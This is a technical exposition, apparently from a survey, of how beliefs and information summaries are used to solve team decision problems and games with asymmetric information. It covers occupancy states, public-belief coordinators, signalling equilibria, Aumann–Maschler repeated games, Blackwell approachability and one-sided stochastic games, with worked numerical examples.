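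The other version, for deterministic policies, keeps the hidden state and the observations but drops the actions. It can do this because past actions affect the future only through the state, and a player who knows its own policy can work out its past actions from its observations. As a result, two past policies can lead to the same distribution even if they prescribed different actions.

The tiger problem shows how this happens. Each player has three actions, so there are nine possible pairs at the first stage. If both players listen, the growls they hear carry information about the tiger's position. The other eight pairs all move the tiger at random and produce uninformative growls, so each combination of tiger position and growls has probability 0.125. The nine pasts therefore reduce to two distributions. Pasts that lead to the same distribution may have earned different rewards, but in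 a team these are added to the total and do not affect which rules are best from then on.

The savings depend on the problem. For the first two stages of the tiger problem, Oliehoek counts 729 joint policies but only 20 distinct distributions. The savings in this problem grow with the number of stages, and for three stages, about 4.8 million policies produce 4,520 distributions. In the hotel benchmark, about 59,000 two-stage policies produce only four. But in a firefighting problem, all 729 two-stage policies produce different distributions.

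Oliehoek also added a check for repeated distributions to a leading search algorithm. With one of the heuristics tested, the algorithm could then solve a five-stage version of the hotel problem on which it had previously run out of memory. Storing the distributions also takes memory, however, and Oliehoek's program ran out while counting those for three stages of the firefighting problem.

Another kind of merger combines histories within a single occupancy state. Two of a player's histories are equivalent if they imply the same joint probabilities for the hidden state and the other players' histories. In the tiger problem, hearing "left" and then "right" is equivalent to hearing "right" and then "left". Dibangoye and colleagues group such histories, and the player can take the same action after any history in a group without loss. This shortens the rules the planner has to choose, whereas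 Oliehoek's method reduces the number of past policies it has to consider. A problem may benefit much more from one method than from the other.

In some problems, the summary doesn't need to include histories. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) considers teams in which each player observes its own part of the state and the parts evolve and produce observations independently. Each player's best action then depends only on its current part of the state, and a distribution over states is sufficient for the planner. Oliehoek obtains this result as the special case in which each player can forget everything but its last observation and the last observations together identify the state.

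### When some information is public

The planner so far has ignored everything that happens during play. If the players share some observations, the planner can use them, because every player can adapt to them. Nayyar and colleagues introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees only this common information. At each stage, the coordinator gives each player a decision rule that maps the player's private information to an action.

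The coordinator faces a single-agent problem. Its hidden state consists of the original state and all the players' private information, and its observations are whatever becomes public. It can therefore maintain a belief Π over this larger hidden state with the Bayes update from the start of this section. If z is the next public observation, Bellman's equation becomes

Vₜ(Π) = max over d of [ R(Π, d) + γ Σ_z P(z | Π, d) Vₜ₊₁(Π′) ].

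Sokota and colleagues call Π the public belief state. In their description of the same construction, the players publicly announce their decision rules as they play.

The belief state and the occupancy state are the two extreme cases of Π. If all information is public, the players have no private information, so the coordinator chooses actions directly and Π is an ordinary belief about the state. If nothing is public, the coordinator receives no observations and Π depends only on the rules chosen so far. If the players also remember their full histories, Π is the occupancy state, and the sum over z disappears from the equation.

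In an intermediate case, rescuer 1's signal is broadcast to both rescuers and rescuer 2's remains private. After a public "left", the coordinator's belief covers four combinations of the victim's location and rescuer 2's signal. The victim is on the left and rescuer 2 has heard "left" with probability 0.64, and the other three combinations have probabilities 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The coordinator can tell rescuer 1 to go left and choose any rule for rescuer 2. If rescuer 2 follows its own signal, they succeed with probability 0.64. If it ignores the signal and also goes left, they succeed with probability 0.8.

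| Public signals | What the coordinator's belief covers | Best plan | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The door and both signals | Each rescuer follows its own signal | 0.64 |
| Rescuer 1's | The door and rescuer 2's signal | Both follow the public signal | 0.80 |
| Both | The door | Both enter the likelier door | 0.80 |

Making the second signal public does not help the rescuers in this game. If it agrees with the first, they would have gone to that door anyway, and if it disagrees, the two doors are equally likely.

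Public information also lets the coordinator break the problem into parts. In an example by Nayyar and colleagues, two players each have a private binary signal and share a public one. Searching over complete strategies requires 256 comparisons, but the coordinator can solve the problem separately for each value of the public signal, which takes only 32 comparisons in total.

Other forms of sharing limit how much the belief has to cover. Oliehoek shows that if every observation becomes public after k stages, a distribution over the state and the players' last k observations is sufficient. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) notes that the occupancy state reduces to the state itself if the players can see that state, and to a belief state if all actions and observations are public.

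Nayyar and colleagues require the public record to keep everything that enters it. If entries could disappear, the coordinator would forget some of its observations and could no longer update its belief in the usual way. They also require that what a player stores privately not depend on the public record. Otherwise, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include the whole record, which grows with time.

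The coordinator's belief is sufficient only if all the players base their rules on it. If one player's rule depends on an old detail of the public record, its partner may need the same detail to predict that player's actions. Fixing one player's policy and finding the other's best response would therefore not show that the belief is enough. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the players can all ignore such details together without lowering the best value the team can achieve.

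### Why a team loses nothing

No coordinator has to be present during the game. Nayyar and colleagues prove this by translating strategies in both directions. Given any strategies for the players, the coordinator can issue the rules those strategies prescribe for the current public record. Given any strategy for the coordinator, each player can read the same public record, work out which rule the coordinator would have issued, and apply it to its own private information. Both translations leave the expected cost unchanged. With no public record, the players agree on the whole list of rules before they start.

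The planner therefore uses no information that the players lack. In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) describe the planner as a trusted third party who plans on behalf of everyone, and they also use it for games with opposed interests. Players in a team have no reason to hide their rules from one another or depart from the best plan.

If both rescuers follow their signals, they succeed with probability 0.64. If one of them switches to always entering the same door, the probability falls to 0.4, and if one does the opposite of its signal, it falls to 0.16. Neither can gain by changing its rule alone, so following the signals is an equilibrium. Always going left together is also an equilibrium, but the planner's recursion finds the better plan because it compares joint rules.

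The players must agree on the same plan, as the matching-coins example in the previous section showed. Garrido-Merchán points out that two separate training runs can each find an optimal plan for such a game, but that players from different runs may earn 0 when paired.

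## When can players with different goals rely on a common belief?

A team's coordinator can compute the public belief because it chose the rules the belief depends on. Players with different goals choose their rules separately and may keep them secret. Each player can still compute a belief from the public record, but only by making assumptions about which rules the others have used.

### A belief that rests on an assumption

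Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the seller knows which. A seller with a sound car always shows the buyer an inspection certificate. A seller with a faulty car shows a forged one with probability q. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who sees a certificate should believe that the car is sound with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q).

This is 1 if the seller never forges, 0.83 if q = 0.2, and 0.5 if the seller always forges.

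Suppose the buyer gains 1 from buying a sound car and loses 3 from buying a faulty one. Buying is worthwhile only if the belief is above 0.75. A buyer who assumes q = 0.2 buys the car and expects to gain 0.33. If the seller in fact always forges, the buyer loses 1 on average. The buyer cannot see q, and the certificate looks the same in both cases.

The buyer can't work out the right belief without also working out the seller's strategy. Suppose a forgery costs the seller 1 and a sale brings in 2. Forging is profitable if the buyer expects no forgeries and trusts every certificate, but not if the buyer expects a forgery for every faulty car and so trusts none. The only value of q at which neither side wants to change strategy is 1/3. The buyer's belief is then 0.75, which makes the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying. The buyer must buy half the time to make the seller of a faulty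 car indifferent between forging and not forging.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use the standard term "signalling" for actions that reveal private information relevant to other players. When signalling occurs, strategies and beliefs depend on each other. They note that signalling does not occur if the private information no longer affects anyone's payoff from the next stage on.

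### Games in which beliefs do not depend on strategies

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* avoids this circularity by restricting the class of games. Its first assumption, carried over from teams, is that information stays in the public record once it enters, and that what players store privately does not depend on that record. The current belief, the current decision rules and the new public observation then determine the next belief.

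The second assumption is strategy independence of beliefs. Any two combinations of strategies that could have produced the same public record must lead to the same belief about the state and the players' private information. The decision rules then drop out of the update, which becomes

Πₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(Πₜ, z),

where Π is the public belief and z is the new public observation.

The car sale violates this assumption because the same certificate leads to a belief of 0.83 under one strategy and 0.5 under another. If the car's condition became public before the buyer decided, the belief would be 0 or 1 regardless of q, and the assumption would hold.

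Whether a game qualifies depends on what becomes public, and when:

| What becomes public | Is the belief independent of strategies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All observations and actions, immediately | Yes | The players have no private information. |
| All observations and actions, one stage later | Yes | Nobody has yet acted on the observations that are still private. |
| All observations and actions, two or more stages later | Not in general | Recent actions are still hidden, and their probabilities depend on the players' rules. |
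| Observations only, after any fixed delay, in a game where actions do not affect the state | Yes | Actions neither change the state nor reveal anything. |
| All actions and a global state, when each player's private local state is redrawn at every stage | Yes | Actions reveal only old local states, which have no effect on what follows. |

In the last case, the new local states may depend on the global state and the players' actions, but not on the old local states. The car sale is like the fourth case in that the seller can't change the car's condition, but it doesn't qualify because the buyer sees the seller's action.

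### One Bayesian game per stage

Under these two assumptions, a solver can work backwards through a series of Bayesian games. A Bayesian game is a single round in which each player receives private information and then acts. For every stage t and every possible public belief Π, chance draws the state and the private information from Π. Each player sees its own part and chooses an action. Player i then receives

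rⁱ(s, a) + Vⁱₜ₊₁(Fₜ(Π, z)),

which is its immediate reward plus the value of the belief that follows. The solver finds an equilibrium of this game, records each player's expected payoff as Vⁱₜ(Π), and moves on to the previous stage.

In a team, the coordinator must choose each decision rule as a whole, because every part of the rule can affect what a public action reveals. Here, a rule affects the next belief only through the action it selects, so a player can find its best response separately for each piece of private information it might hold.

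In the paper's two-stage example, each player tries to minimise its costs. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 sees the state, while player 2 receives a signal that is correct with probability 2/3. Both then choose 0 or 1, and everything becomes public one stage later. Player 2 incurs a cost of 1 whenever the players' choices differ. Player 1 incurs a cost of 1 in state 0 if both choose 0, and in state 1 if player 2 chooses 1.

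Both players always choosing 1 is an equilibrium at the second stage. Player 2 avoids its cost by matching player 1, and player 1's cost does not depend on its own choice. Player 1's expected cost is therefore the probability of state 1. This probability is 0.75 if the players' first choices matched in state 0, 0.5 if they matched in state 1, and 0.6 if they differed.

These three numbers are player 1's future costs in the first-stage game. That game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses the opposite of what it sees. For example, if player 1 sees state 0, it expects player 2 to choose 1 with probability 2/3. Choosing 1 then has a total expected cost of 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.70, compared with 0.98 for choosing 0. Over the whole game, the expected cost is about 0.78 for player 1 and about 0.33 for player 2.

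In a longer version of this game, only three beliefs would be possible at each stage after the first, so the solver would have to solve only three Bayesian games at each of those stages. In other games, the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of stages. Trying every strategy would still be much slower, because the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially.

If players can randomise, every Bayesian game with finitely many possibilities has an equilibrium, so the backward induction always produces a solution. The paper calls it a common-information Markov perfect equilibrium. Each player acts only on the public belief and its own private information, but the solution is a Nash equilibrium even if players are free to use their full histories. When one player ignores everything in the public record except the public belief, the other loses nothing by doing the same.

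### Equilibria that the method misses

If the other player does use those details, ignoring them may lower a player's payoff. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a small example. Alice publicly picks 0 or 1. She gains that amount and Bob loses it. Bob then picks −1 or 1, which is added to Alice's payoff and leaves his own unchanged.

Nothing is hidden in this game, so the public belief is the same whatever Alice does. If Bob acts only on the belief, he must respond the same way to both of her choices. Alice therefore picks 1, and Bob ends up with −1. Bob could instead pick 1 if Alice picks 0 and −1 if she picks 1. Alice would then get a total of 1 from picking 0 and 0 from picking 1, so she would pick 0 and Bob would lose nothing. This is also an equilibrium, but it requires Bob to remember a choice that no longer affects any future payoff.

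All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so missing some of them does not change it. In other games, the method may miss outcomes that one or both players would prefer.

The same limitation applies even when the method gives a unique answer. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to games with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. The public belief is then a normal distribution whose covariance does not depend on what the players do or observe, so the solver has to track only the mean. If costs are quadratic and meet some further conditions, there is exactly one common-information Markov perfect equilibrium, which can be found by solving a series of linear equations. But these games can have other Nash equilibria, and Gupta and colleagues describe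 a two-stage game with a continuum of them.

### When actions reveal private information

If beliefs do depend on strategies, a secret deviation makes the other players' belief wrong. Suppose the buyer assumes that q = 0.2, but a planner acting for the seller switches to q = 1. After seeing a certificate, the buyer believes that the car is sound with probability 0.83, but the correct probability is 0.5. A planner that can't see the car needs both numbers, 0.5 to predict the car's condition and 0.83 to predict what the buyer will do. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* notes that its argument fails here, because the best response may no longer depend on the public belief alone.

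However, the actual seller knows whether the car is sound and does not need the 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues study games with a similar structure. Each player sees its own local state, all actions are public, and the local states evolve independently given those actions. They prove that if every other player bases its actions on the public belief and its own current local state, the remaining player has a best response of the same form.

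Their solution is a type of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Each strategy must be optimal after every possible history given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an action that the strategies never prescribe, so Ouyang and colleagues allow any belief compatible with the game's dynamics in that case. In what they call a common-information perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the players share one public belief. Each player's action depends on its current local state and on public information, which is summarised by the shared belief and a second belief formed without drawing inferences from past actions.

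A solver can still work backwards one stage at a time, but each stage is harder because the next belief depends on the current rules, and the best current rules depend on the value of the next belief. The solver therefore has to find rules and a belief update that are consistent with each other, just as q = 1/3 had to be consistent with a buyer who buys half the time. If it succeeds for every belief at every stage, the solutions together form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole game.

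This approach may not yield an equilibrium. The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists require payoffs to change continuously with the players' strategies, and Ouyang and colleagues show that payoffs may not do so here. In their example, two players share a communication channel, and each can store one packet of data. If exactly one player sends a packet, both earn 1. If both send at once, the packets collide and stay in storage. A new packet arrives for each player with probability 0.5 at every stage, and a player whose storage is full loses 2 when one arrives.

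In the last stage of the computed equilibrium, suppose the public probability that player 2 has a packet is 0.5. If the public probability that player 1 has a packet is just below 2/3, both players send whenever they can, and a player 1 with a packet has an expected payoff of 0. When player 1's probability reaches 2/3, player 2 stops sending and that payoff jumps to 1. The rules used earlier determine player 1's probability, so a tiny change in those rules can have a large effect on later payoffs.

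This game does have a common-information perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Ouyang and colleagues computed numerically for two stages. They also proved that one exists in games where actions don't affect the local states and each player's private information matters only to the other players' payoffs. These games have an equilibrium in which players ignore their private information. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that an equilibrium exists in their general model too, but according to Tang and colleagues, a 2023 paper on games among teams disproved this with a counterexample.

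*A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) extends the approach to games with hidden actions, noisy private observations and states that influence one another. Private histories in such games can become long, so each player replaces its own with a shorter summary. Together with the public record, the summaries must predict the next public observation, the next summaries, the current rewards and the other players' summaries as accurately as the full private histories would. For example, a player who sees the whole state may need to remember only its current value. The public belief then only needs to cover the state and these summaries.

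Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that a player loses nothing by using its summary if the others use theirs. The proof assumes that if one player can detect a deviation, everyone can detect it at the same time from public information. Otherwise, a player could learn privately that the shared belief was wrong. As in the earlier model, the backward induction gives an equilibrium if each stage has a solution, but Tavafoghi and colleagues guarantee that one exists only under additional conditions.

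### Two kinds of sufficient summary

Tang and colleagues ask more generally which summaries guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and which also preserve all equilibrium payoffs. They consider summaries that do not depend on the players' strategies. Player i computes a summary kⁱ from its history hⁱ and can update it using only the previous summary and new information.

The summaries are mutually sufficient if two conditions hold for every player i whenever the other players base their actions on their own summaries:

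P(kⁱₜ₊₁ | hⁱₜ, aⁱₜ) = P(kⁱₜ₊₁ | kⁱₜ, aⁱₜ)

E[rⁱₜ | hⁱₜ, aⁱₜ] = E[rⁱₜ | kⁱₜ, aⁱₜ].

The summary must predict its own next value and the player's reward as accurately as the full history does. These are probabilistic versions of the two conditions that made a summary sufficient for a single planner. In the game with Alice, Bob's summary can be empty. His actions don't affect his own payoff, so he loses nothing by forgetting Alice's choice.

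Unilateral sufficiency is stricter, because a player's summary must be adequate even if the other players use their full histories. Let h be the histories of all players and h⁻ⁱ the histories of everyone except player i. The summary kⁱ is unilaterally sufficient if, for every combination of strategies,

P(s, h | kⁱ) = F(hⁱ | kⁱ) × Φ(s, h⁻ⁱ | kⁱ),

where F may depend only on player i's strategy and Φ only on the other players' strategies. Given the summary, the details that player i has dropped must therefore reveal nothing more about the state, the other players' histories or the strategies they are using. Bob's empty summary fails this test, because the history he drops is Alice's choice, and its probabilities depend on her strategy.

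Tang and colleagues prove results for Nash and sequential equilibria. In a sequential equilibrium, strategies must be optimal even after histories that the players' own strategies rule out. The beliefs at those histories come from nearby strategies that give every action at least a small probability.

| If all players use summaries that are | Nash equilibria | Sequential equilibria |
|---|---|---|
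| Mutually sufficient | At least one exists | At least one exists |
| Unilaterally sufficient | The set of equilibrium payoffs is the same as with full histories | The set of equilibrium payoffs is the same as with full histories |

In the backward induction for strategy-independent beliefs, the public belief and a player's private information are together mutually sufficient, so these results guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The two are not unilaterally sufficient in general, so the backward induction may miss some equilibrium payoffs.

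A unilaterally sufficient summary often has to keep more of the public record. In a version of Ouyang and colleagues' model with independent local states, a player can forget all its past local states but must keep its current one and the entire public record. To the other players, a strategy that depends on past local states looks the same as one that uses a private coin toss, so the player can toss a coin instead without changing anyone's payoffs.

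Even unilateral sufficiency does not preserve all payoffs under every definition of equilibrium. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any beliefs after an unexpected action. In another game from Tang and colleagues, Bob can gain 0.2 at Alice's expense. Afterwards, Alice and Bob each name −1, 0 or 1, and Bob loses 1 if they name the same number. Alice earns 1 if she names 0 or correctly guesses Bob's type, which is −1 or 1.

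Alice can deter Bob from taking the 0.2 by naming each of three numbers with probability 1/3, which would make him lose 1/3 on average. But no single belief about Bob's type makes all three numbers equally good for her. If she has also seen an irrelevant coin toss, she can hold one belief after heads and the opposite belief after tails, and the two beliefs together justify the threat. A unilaterally sufficient summary drops the coin toss, so the threat is no longer justified. Sequential equilibrium avoids this problem because it requires Alice to hold the same belief after heads and tails.

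### One belief, two different responses

Neither result covers summaries that depend on the players' strategies, such as the public belief in a game with signalling. Tang and colleagues give a two-stage zero-sum game in which using these summaries eliminates every equilibrium.

The initial state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She chooses −1 or +1, and the new state is the initial state multiplied by her choice. Bob sees her choice but neither state, and then chooses Up or Down. Alice earns c, a number between 0 and 1/3, for choosing +1. She also earns 2 if the new state is +1 and Bob chooses Up, or 1 if the new state is −1 and Bob chooses Down. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

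This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In it, Alice makes the new state +1 with probability 1/3, whichever state she starts from. Bob therefore believes the new state is +1 with probability 1/3 after either of her choices. His expected loss is 2 × 1/3 from Up and 1 × 2/3 from Down, so he is indifferent. But in equilibrium he must choose Up with probability 1/3 + c after seeing −1 and 1/3 − c after seeing +1.

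With a bonus of 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.23, and the difference exactly offsets Alice's bonus. If Bob chose Up with probability 1/3 in both cases, Alice would earn 2/3 on average from the second stage whatever she did, so she would always choose +1 to collect the bonus. The new state would then be equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Bob would do better by always choosing Down.

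A strategy based only on the belief has to use the same probability whenever the belief is 1/3, so it cannot be Bob's equilibrium strategy. The game has no other equilibrium, so none exists in which both players use belief-based strategies. Bob is like the car buyer, whose belief of 0.75 made buying and not buying equally good but did not determine how often to buy. In both cases, the right probability depends on what would tempt the other player to deviate. For Bob, that depends on Alice's action, so he has to remember her action as well as the belief. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any strategy-dependent summary can guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

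## What does a belief preserve when only one opponent is informed?

In the zero-sum game that ended the previous section, only Alice saw the state, and Bob could not play well using only his belief. Aumann and Maschler began studying games with such one-sided information in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes their model. One of several payoff matrices is chosen at random, and only one player learns which. The two players then play that matrix repeatedly. Each sees the other's actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the matrix.

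In the standard example there are two equally likely states:

| Informed player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 | 0 in both states |
| Bottom | 0 in both states | 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 |

The informed player chooses the row, and the uninformed player chooses the column and loses whatever the informed player wins. If they play only once, the informed player should choose Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. Let p be the probability of state 1. The uninformed player then loses p on average by choosing Left and 1 − p by choosing Right, so the value of the game is min(p, 1 − p), which is 1/2 when the states are equally likely.

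Over many rounds this is a poor strategy because the first action reveals the state. From then on, the uninformed player can choose Right in state 1 and Left in state 2 and lose nothing. The informed player does better by ignoring what it knows. If it chooses Top with probability 1 − p in both states, it earns an average of p(1 − p) per round against either column, which is 1/4 when p = 1/2.

### A recursion over the uninformed player's belief

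Let Wₙ(p) be the total payoff that the informed player can guarantee over n rounds. Its decision rule x gives the probability of each action in each state. Action i then occurs with some overall probability λᵢ, and Bayes' rule moves the uninformed player's belief from p to pᵢ. If y is the uninformed player's probability of choosing Left and r is the expected payoff of the current round, then

Wₙ₊₁(p) = max over x of min over y of [ r(p, x, y) + Σᵢ λᵢ Wₙ(pᵢ) ].

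The uninformed player's choice affects only r. It has no secret to reveal, so its actions do not change the belief.

In a two-round game with even odds, suppose the informed player first picks the row that matches the state with probability m, where m is at least 1/2. The player earns m/2 in the first round. The belief then puts probability m on one state and 1 − m on the other, so the last round is worth 1 − m. The total is 1 − m/2, which is largest at m = 1/2. The informed player should hide the state in the first round, earning 1/4, and use it in the last, earning 1/2. Revealing the state at once would earn only 1/2 in total. The same calculation gives a total of 1 for three rounds, so the average per round falls from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.333 as the game goes from one round to three.

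The value is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph never lies below the line segment joining any two of its points. Because the informed player knows the state, it can choose a best response to any fixed strategy of the uninformed player in each state separately. If these responses earn z₁ and z₂, the average payoff is pz₁ + (1 − p)z₂, a straight line in p. The uninformed player picks the strategy whose line is lowest at p, so the value is the lower edge of a collection of straight lines, which is concave.

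### How much of the secret to use

Let u(p) be the value of a round at belief p when the informed player ignores the state. The informed player can always secure this much on average, but it may do better by revealing something. By Renault's "splitting lemma", it can move the belief to any set of new values, with any probabilities, as long as the new beliefs average to p. It does this by choosing its first action with probabilities that depend on the state, and it can then ignore the state for the rest of the game. The best average it can reach this way is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

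Renault's three introductory examples, all starting from even odds, call for different amounts of revelation:

| Game | Average if it reveals nothing | Average if it reveals everything | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 at bottom-right in state 1 or top-left in state 2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| The standard example | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three columns, with rows (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2) in state 1, and (0, 4, −2) and (0, 4, 2) in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

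In the three-column game, the informed player should reveal part of what it knows. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, then repeats whichever row it picked forever. The belief in state 1 moves to 3/4 or 1/4, and u is 1 at both beliefs.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player can't do better than cav u(p) in the long run. The belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value, so the expected sum of its squared changes is at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts. In most rounds of a long game, the belief therefore barely changes. In those rounds, the informed player's action barely depends on the state, so that player can't earn much more than u at the current belief. The average of u over the beliefs that may arise is at most cav u(p).

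This argument also bounds the value of a finite game. In the standard example at even odds, the average over n rounds lies between 1/4 and 1/4 + 1/√n. The upper bound is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

### A belief that its owner cannot compute

In that proof, the uninformed player responds to the current belief in every round. Like the car buyer in the previous section, this player needs to know its opponent's strategy to compute the belief, as Renault points out. This requirement matters in actual play but not for finding the value, because the minimax theorem lets an analyst fix the informed player's strategy first and look for the best response to it.

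In the two-round game, when the informed player follows its optimal strategy, the belief is still 1/2 after the first round, whichever row it chose. Left and Right are then equally good in the last round, so an uninformed player who looks only at the belief might toss a fair coin in both rounds. An informed player who expects this can match the state in both rounds and earn 1/2 each time, for a total of 1 instead of 3/4.

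The uninformed player can prevent this by starting with a fair coin and then choosing Left with probability 1/4 after Top and 3/4 after Bottom:

| Informed player's rows | Expected total in state 1 | Expected total in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Top | 3/4 | 0 |
| Top, Bottom | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Bottom, Top | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Bottom, Bottom | 0 | 3/4 |

No sequence of rows earns more than 3/4 in either state. But the strategy reacts differently to Top and Bottom even though the computed belief is 1/2 after both, so the strategy can't be a function of that belief. The recursion over beliefs preserves the value and gives the informed player an optimal strategy, but it does not give one to the uninformed player, whose belief it tracks.

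The informed player can compute the belief because it knows its own decision rule and sees the actions, which is all that Bayes' rule requires. Renault notes that the belief does not depend on the uninformed player's strategy, so the informed player's calculation stays correct even if its opponent does something unexpected.

### Holding down the payoff in both states

The uninformed player can use the public record to compute what the informed player would have earned so far in each state. In the standard example, each round of top-left adds 1 to the total for state 1, and each round of bottom-right adds 1 to the total for state 2. The uninformed player doesn't know which state is the true one, so it tries to keep both totals low.

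Blackwell (1956) had already studied games whose payoffs are vectors. He called a set of vectors approachable if a player can force the average payoff vector towards it, whatever the opponent does. A player can approach a closed convex set if, for each way the opponent might randomise in one round, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff vector inside the set.

Here the target is the set of vectors with both entries at most 1/4. If the informed player chose Top with a known probability q, the uninformed player could choose Left with probability 1 − q. Each account would then rise by q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 1/4. The target therefore passes the test, so by Blackwell's theorem the uninformed player has a strategy that works without knowing q.

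That strategy depends on how far each average exceeds 1/4. Let e₁ and e₂ be the excesses, with an average below the limit counted as an excess of 0. If both are 0, the uninformed player may do anything. Otherwise it chooses Left with probability e₂/(e₁ + e₂). For example, averages of 0.35 and 0.27 give excesses of 0.10 and 0.02, so it chooses Left with probability 1/6. Left is less likely here because it risks adding to the account that is further over its limit. If an opponent chooses Top in every round, only the first account can go over, and when it does, the uninformed player chooses Right until the average is back down to 1/4.

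The expected distance from the target after n rounds is at most 2/√n in this game, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. The uninformed player therefore holds the long-run average to 1/4 in both states at once. Kohlberg showed in 1975 that such a strategy is optimal in the repeated game generally, with limits given by a straight line that touches cav u at the starting belief. In the standard example, the limits are (1 − p)² in state 1 and p² in state 2. With p = 0.8, they are 0.04 and 0.64. Their average, weighted by the probability of each state, is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

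### De Meyer's dual game

Blackwell's strategy is optimal for the long-run average but need not be optimal in a short game, such as one with two rounds. De Meyer introduced the dual game in 1996 for games of fixed length. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, explain that the recursion over beliefs builds optimal strategies only for the informed player, and that De Meyer wanted a recursion that would do the same for the uninformed player.

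In the dual game, the informed player chooses the state and has an amount subtracted from their payoff, x₁ for state 1 or x₂ for state 2. The uninformed player knows both amounts but not the choice. Let w(x) be the value of this game to the informed player. If w(x) is 0 or less, the informed player can't guarantee a gain by choosing either state, so the uninformed player must have a strategy that holds the payoff before subtraction to at most x₁ in state 1 and x₂ in state 2.

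The values of the two games determine each other:

w(x) = max over p of [ W(p) − px₁ − (1 − p)x₂ ]

W(p) = min over x of [ w(x) + px₁ + (1 − p)x₂ ].

Suppose x achieves the minimum in the lower equation. An optimal strategy for the uninformed player in the dual game keeps the payoff in each state to at most that state's entry in x plus w(x). The average of this bound over the states, weighted by p, is W(p), so the strategy is also optimal in the original game.

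The dual game also has a recursion of its own. Write G(i, y) for the vector of expected payoffs, one per state, when the informed player takes action i and the uninformed player randomises according to y. Then

wₙ₊₁(x) = min over y of max over i of wₙ(x − G(i, y)).

When no rounds remain, w₀(x) is the larger of −x₁ and −x₂, so the uninformed player has stayed within its limits if neither x₁ nor x₂ is negative.

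This recursion produces the strategy in the table above. The uninformed player starts with limits of (3/4, 3/4) and chooses Left with probability 1/2. If it then sees Top, which would have earned 1/2 on average in state 1 and nothing in state 2, its remaining limits are (1/4, 3/4). Choosing Left with probability 1/4 in the last round meets both exactly. After Bottom, the limits are (3/4, 1/4), so it chooses Left with probability 3/4. Each update uses only the player's own rule and the action it saw, not the opponent's strategy.

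This independence leaves the uninformed player with several objectives, one for each state. With one round left, choosing Left with probability y lets the opponent earn y in state 1 and 1 − y in state 2, so lowering one raises the other. Before play starts, the player can weight the two payoffs by the odds p and minimise the sum. Later, the right weights would be the current belief, which the player can't compute, so it has to carry the whole vector of payoffs forward. If both players have private information, neither can compute the belief without the other's strategy, as Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton note, and both face this problem.

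### When the state changes

In Aumann and Maschler's games, the state never changes and every action is public. In a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, the state changes randomly, with probabilities that depend on both players' actions. The informed player sees everything, including the state and the other player's actions and observations, while the uninformed player sees only its own actions and some noisy observations. Security researchers use these games to plan for the worst case. For example, a patroller can't see where the intruder is and looks for a strategy that works even if the intruder sees the patroller's every move.

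*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) gave the first general algorithm with a guarantee for this class. It measures payoffs for the uninformed player, who now maximises. The value of a fixed strategy for that player is again linear in the initial belief, because the opponent knows the starting state and can respond to each one separately. The value function is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, whereas Aumann and Maschler's was concave.

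Let b be the belief, a the uninformed player's action, and o its observation. Write π for the uninformed player's probabilities of its actions and μ for the informed player's rule, which maps each state to probabilities of actions. The equation for the value is

V(b) = min over μ of max over π of [ R(b, π, μ) + γ Σ over a and o of π(a) P(o | b, a, μ) V(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after a and o. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess shrinks the error by at least the factor γ each time, so the process converges to the correct value. But the next belief b′ depends on μ, just as the belief in the repeated game depended on the informed player's rule.

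The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on V. It simulates play from the initial belief, heads for beliefs where the bounds are too far apart, and tightens them there until the gap at the initial belief is small enough. Unlike in a problem with a single decision maker, the informed player can alter its rule slightly and steer the game to a belief very close to one already dealt with. Horák and colleagues therefore require enough accuracy at each belief to cover a small neighbourhood around it, and they use a limit on how steep V can be to prove that the search ends. They tested the algorithm on patrolling, pursuit and search games, some with more than 4,000 states.

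*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020), by Horák, Bošanský and two others, extracts a policy for each player. The informed player tracks b, solves the one-stage problem at b, and acts on the part of μ for the true state. The uninformed player can't do the same, for the reason shown by the two-round game.

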